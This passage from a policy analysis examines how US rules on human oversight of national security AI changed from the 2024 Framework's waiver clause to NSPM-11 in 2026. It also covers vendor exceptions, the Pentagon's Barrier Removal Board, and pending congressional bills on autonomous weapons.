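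The board could have recommended that an agency stop using an AI system, but could not have ordered it to. In July 2024 the ACLU and Brennan Center described the existing safeguards for national security AI as "largely unenforceable", to the extent that they existed, and asked the board to call for a halt wherever a system was unreliable or too dangerous. A public recommendation can be effective because an agency that rejects it has to defend itself to Congress and the press, but an agency backed by a determined President could still keep using the system.

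In 2023, Toomey wanted the President to give national security agencies the same baseline rules as civilian ones, with changes only for specific uses and only where national security strictly required them. He wanted Congress to legislate if the President did not act. The Framework adopted much of the civilian rules' structure the following year, but not his strict test for exceptions.

One could reasonably object that an outside overseer would give more people access to secret systems, that its reviews could delay a tool soldiers need, and that agencies might write less candid risk assessments if they expected critics to read them. The secrecy objection is the weakest, because the Oversight Board already handles classified information and Patel and Toomey found no complaints about access in its reports. Delay would be a serious problem only if the overseer had to approve tools in advance,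 which Patel and Toomey did not propose.

A bigger problem is that a President can disable such a body, or Congress can neglect it. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, counted the board among the first line of defense inside the executive branch, along with privacy officers and inspectors general, and warned that it was about to have too few members to function. By the time the minimum practices fell due in 2025, most of the board's seats were empty and it had again lost its quorum, so an expanded mandate would not have helped much. One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, a discussion of the board's future, said that without a quorum the board could not publish reports such as its long-running study of facial recognition at airports.

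### If the waiver clause had been deleted

Removing the waiver clause from the Framework, and changing nothing else in it, would not have given courts any more power. The footnote would still have blocked a suit based on the Framework, and most of the people affected would still not have known that an AI system was involved. To remove the clause, Biden would also have had to amend NSM-25, which required agencies to have a waiver process.

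Without the waiver clause, the duty would have been somewhat stronger inside the executive branch. An agency that dropped human oversight altogether would have violated the policy, with no waiver to cite. Inspectors general and whistleblowers could have reported the violation without disputing a Chief AI Officer's reasons. But deleting the clause would also have removed the waiver log, the three-day notice and the reports to Congress, the only records in which an agency had to admit setting aside a safeguard.

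Agencies would also have kept the easier ways to avoid the practice, such as deciding that a tool's output was not a principal basis for a decision, in which case none of the safeguards applied. Civilian agencies have done this far more often than they have used waivers. National security agencies may have behaved differently, but they had the same option and did not have to publish their reasons.

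For many of the remaining tools, agencies could have relied on the duty's soft wording. In the airport example, the agency could have decided that checking a weekly sample of flags was "appropriate". That would have solved its staffing problem without a waiver, a written finding or a report to anyone. A superior could have rejected this convenient interpretation, but could also have rejected a bad waiver.

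Deleting the waiver clause would have made more difference to practices with firmer wording, such as realistic testing, because an agency that has done no testing cannot easily interpret that requirement in a way that excuses it. For human oversight, the clause was probably a smaller weakness than either self-classification or the word "appropriate".

The President could have rescinded a Framework without waivers just as easily. Trump ended NSM-25 and its associated guidance with one sentence of NSPM-11, and he did not need the consent of Congress or any agency. Without waivers, the policy might even have been rescinded sooner, because an agency with an urgent operation and no lawful exception would have had a strong reason to ask the White House to repeal the whole policy.

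The duty would therefore still have depended on the executive branch's willingness to enforce it against itself. Outside enforcement would have required a statute that specified which decisions a person must review and what the review involves, and that let someone outside the agency see the records and sue over violations.

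## The 2026 rules that replaced the framework and the waivers they allow

In NSPM-11, President Trump replaced the twelve minimum practices with broad standards for AI systems. The only waiver in the memorandum lets agencies keep buying from AI companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end. No published White House rule now requires human oversight of high-impact uses, so Chief AI Officers no longer need to waive it.

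### What Trump removed and what he put in place

The White House built NSPM-11 around four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must remove barriers to using AI and adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers. Most of the remaining safeguards are under assurance and accountability.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives. Controllability, the closest of the four to human oversight, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

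These standards apply to every AI system, not just high-impact ones, and NSPM-11 gives nobody the power to waive them. In both respects they are stricter than the Framework. But they govern how a system is designed and do not require a person to check any particular decision. In the invented airport example, the agency could plausibly meet the controllability standard with a screen showing how many passengers the tool flags and a switch to turn it off. It could end analysts' checks of the flags without a waiver, a written finding or a report to anyone.

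The accountability pillar of NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met. Those obligations are to respect civil liberties and privacy law, and not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. They do not include keeping a person involved in AI-based decisions. A commander would still be accountable for a bad strike under ordinary military law, as before NSPM-11. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, where Trump criticizes America's competitors for having little regard for it.

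Some of the Framework's other rules have rough counterparts.

| Rule in the Framework | Closest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Human consideration and/or oversight | Controllable systems; accountable commanders and agency heads |
| Realistic testing | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due for White House review by 3 October 2026 |
| Operator training | An AI curriculum covering capabilities and limitations, due by 3 October 2026 |
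| Mitigation of unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Ban on embedding "ideological bias"; general duty to respect civil liberties |
| Processes against over-reliance | None |
| Escalation of risky uses to senior leaders | None |
| Ban on removing humans from critical nuclear decisions | None |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | None |
| Reports and public counts of waivers | None |

The 2026 rules kept more of the testing and training requirements than of any others, probably because testing and training also help agencies get working systems. Most of the dropped requirements had either delayed the use of a tool or required agencies to tell someone else about it.

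### The vendor waiver in section 3(b)

In section 3(b), Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order applies to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies with national security systems. They must end these contracts as far as the law allows, either for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

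The provision followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, explains that Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, so it designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

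The law firm Crowell & Moring reads section 3(b) as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The drafters very likely intended this, but none of the pillars expressly forbids such limits. The assurance pillar forbids a company to have the "capability" to prevent the use of a system that staff depend on. This clearly covers a remote off switch, but less clearly a contract term that the company could enforce only by going to court. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that a single refusal would not be enough.

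Agency heads may set up a process for granting exceptions where keeping the company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". The memorandum's examples are urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. An exception can last up to a year, and the agency must reduce the risks and supervise the arrangement more closely. The agency head must report the exception in writing within 30 days to the National Security Advisor and the President's science and technology adviser, and cannot delegate that report.

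The one-year limit and the report to the National Security Advisor resemble the waiver clause in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, but the two powers have different effects.

| | Framework waiver (2024) | Vendor exception (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency could set aside | One or more minimum practices for an AI application or component | The order to end a company's contracts |
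| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer personally | Whoever the agency head's process names |
| Test | Following the practice would cause one of three harms | The relationship is "necessary" |
| Longest duration | One year, renewable | One year; renewal not mentioned |
| Conditions | None stated | Risk mitigation and "enhanced oversight" |
| First report outside the agency | Within three days | Within 30 days |
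| Reports to Congress and the public | Yearly | None required |

Unlike a Framework waiver, which removed a safeguard from an AI tool, a vendor exception could keep one in place. For example, if an intelligence agency uses an exception to keep a supplier whose contract forbids using its model for domestic mass surveillance, that limit could last another year. The exception would not guarantee this, because the agency could keep the supplier and still insist on removing the limit.

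The test is also stricter than the Framework's operations ground, at least on paper. In 2024, civil society groups asked the White House to allow waivers of AI safeguards only when "strictly necessary". An agency now has to show necessity to keep a supplier, though it never had to show it to drop human oversight. How strict the test is in practice will depend on which other suppliers are available. According to the White House fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to deploy eight leading AI companies' systems on its classified networks. An agency head who wanted an exception might have to explain why none of the other suppliers would do.

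Michael Horowitz, Nguyen's co-author, asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Exceptions could reduce that loss, but only if an agency head defended the company to the White House, and few would be keen to do so after a public fight with it.

### The governance policy due in September 2026

Chief AI Officers could regain a waiver power through a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems. In section 3(c), Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September 2026 to issue it. The policy must cover implementation and reporting and, "to the extent appropriate", be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21.

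Neither body seems to have published this policy by early December 2026. They may have missed the deadline or issued the policy only inside the government. Trump did not require them to make it public, whereas Biden had required this for the Framework. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due the same day, which could contain further rules.

The committee's guidance can take effect without being published. A week after NSPM-11, Trump reorganized the committee in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which is mainly about cybersecurity. Agencies must comply with the committee's directives, and the committee must keep its guidance on a portal for owners and operators of national security systems. NSPM-12 does not give the public access to that portal.

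A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its four members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the OMB Director and the NSA Director, all acting through subordinates, three of whom are chief information officers. The committee reserves no seat for a privacy and civil liberties officer, although the Attorney General can recommend an adviser and the committee can add others. This is a sensible group for writing rules on network security, but it is less obviously suited to deciding when a person should review a watchlist entry.

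Trump also ordered agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their national security systems. The new inventory partly replaces the Framework's, but agencies do not have to identify in it which systems use AI or which uses could harm people.

If the new policy closely follows M-25-21, Chief AI Officers will again be able to waive human oversight, on grounds similar to those in the Framework. As under the civilian rules, waivers would have no fixed end date, limited pilots would be exempt, people affected by some decisions would have access to human review, and summaries of waivers would be public.

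The drafters could drop any of these as inappropriate for secret work. They could most easily justify dropping the public summaries and the human reviews, because both could reveal to people that the government had used AI on them. They would have little reason to drop the pilot exemption, which speeds adoption. A policy "aligned" with M-25-21 could therefore keep its flexibility without much of its transparency.

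Agencies also do not have to update their own rules until the delayed new guidance comes out. Until then, human oversight depends largely on older documents. These include DoD Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons, which Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update by 3 September, and ICD 505 for intelligence agencies, if it survived the rescission.

### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

The Pentagon had already created another way to waive its rules. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) that called for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the department's technology programs, was to set up the board. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification, contracting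 and hiring, and in "other policies" that slow experimentation and fielding.

The memo contains almost none of the limits in the Framework's waiver clause. The board does not have to make a finding, consult a privacy officer, set an end date or report to anyone outside the department. In a speech covered by the US Air Force's Air University, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team". He said the department now treated barriers such as testing and contracting as "operational risks".

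The Framework was still in force in January 2026. The better reading of the memo is that the board could not waive the Framework's minimum practices, because a cabinet secretary cannot give a board power to override the President's policy. Read literally, however, the memo would have let the board waive human oversight for an intelligence tool without involving the Chief AI Officer, because the minimum practices were non-statutory. The board could probably waive the department's own guidance on how to apply the President's policy, such as a rule that an analyst must check every match. There is no public evidence that it waived the practices or the guidance.

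Hegseth's memo also put pressure on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who served as its Chief AI Officer and held the Framework's waiver power. The officer had to measure how fast priority projects deployed AI and bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". An officer with those instructions could easily have called a slow safeguard an unacceptable impediment to operations.

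The memo also directed procurement officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Together with section 3(b), this makes it harder for suppliers to require human oversight themselves. A company that insisted on human approval of strikes would probably have to persuade the department to adopt that rule or Congress to enact it.

### What Congress has enacted and is considering

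The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so Congress could prevent it from waiving human oversight by writing that requirement into law. So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report. Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of waiving DoD Directive 3000.09. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last.

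Senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Earlier laws required briefings on changes to the directive and, through 2029, annual reports on approvals, deployments and waivers. Section 1061 also requires early notice of individual waivers.

Section 1061 gives Congress better information about weapons waivers than the Framework would have given it about other AI. A section 1061 notice arrives within a month and includes reasons, while the Section 803 report could arrive many months after a waiver. The notice also goes to the committees that oversee the Pentagon, which the Section 803 law does not name. But section 1061 does not cover watchlists, immigration screening or intelligence analysis. It also shares a weakness with the Framework.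 Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to send a new notice when a waiver lasts longer than it predicted, and they suggest that Congress require one.

Two other sections of the 2026 act could lead to stronger rules later. Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a common method for assessing AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. The team must assess major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool used by 40 specialists could fall outside the mandatory assessments. Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed by the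 end of June 2026.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. By mid-October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress does not seem to have agreed on a final text since then. A week after that article, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

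The Senate committee's version would turn much of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the existing directive leaves without a clear definition. The bill gives the phrase more content. Systems would need to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
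- include ways to intervene or shut the system down, and a fail-safe for manual control
- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

An inspector could check for each of these features much more easily than for the Framework's "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight". The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a record of failures and near misses. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

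The Senate committee did not directly address the directive's existing waiver process, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so it is unclear whether that process would survive. An agency generally cannot waive a statute unless Congress lets it, which suggests that the Deputy Secretary would lose any power to waive the human-judgment standard itself. The department could reply that the bill writes the existing review process into law, and that this process has always allowed exceptions in urgent cases. If Congress wants exceptions, it should say who can grant them and when, because otherwise Pentagon lawyers would decide.

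The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. This would make it easier to hold a named commander accountable, much as the Framework's human-oversight practice did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the House had not strengthened requirements for human oversight and control of autonomous weapons.

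Several senators wanted firmer limits. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action taken by an autonomous weapon system, Gizmodo reported. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons or using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Elissa Slotkin proposed banning three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The Senate committee instead drew mainly on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Arms Control Association found less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

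All these bills focus on the military. None of the provisions described here would restore the analysts' checks in the airport example, because Homeland Security runs that tool and it is not a weapon.

### How much the change matters

EPIC argues that Trump removed real protection. It says NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties but gives agencies little information about how to protect them, whereas the Framework set out concrete steps. EPIC wrote its short statement four days after NSPM-11 and did not discuss the governance policy that Trump had ordered. That policy could still supply some of what EPIC found missing, but no text has been published three months after the deadline, which strengthens EPIC's criticism.

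Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". He points to the emphasis on human responsibility and on holding commanders accountable for how they use AI, an approach that experts from both parties have supported for years. He also thinks updating the autonomous weapons directive makes sense given how fast the technology has changed. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, and argues that accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks.

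Horowitz's and EPIC's readings conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz worked on military capabilities, and the same directive governed autonomous weapons before and after June 2026. Continuity is a fair description for those weapons, at least until the Pentagon updates the directive. EPIC works on privacy and surveillance, where the Framework had been the main source of specific AI safeguards, and it has the better argument on watchlisting, immigration and intelligence analysis. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), from the military affairs site Small Wars Journal, also describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

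Nguyen sees NSPM-11 as more than deregulation. He thinks the government is trying to control a technology that it depends on but did not build, and that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He expects agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and disconnect them when they go wrong. But he warns that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation.

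His main proposal is for Congress to write the important parts of the policy into law, including the updated weapons rules, the accountability provisions and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He argues that neither the President nor an AI company should set the limits alone. The Anthropic dispute supports his argument, because questions that affect the whole country depended on a contract between one company and one department.

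A statute would last longer than a memorandum because a later President could not rescind it alone. But copying NSPM-11's wording into law would achieve little. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, and a duty to build "controllable" systems would not require anyone to review a decision. Congress would have to define the review it wants and say who can grant an exception. The Senate committee has begun to do this for weapons, but it has left the question of exceptions open.
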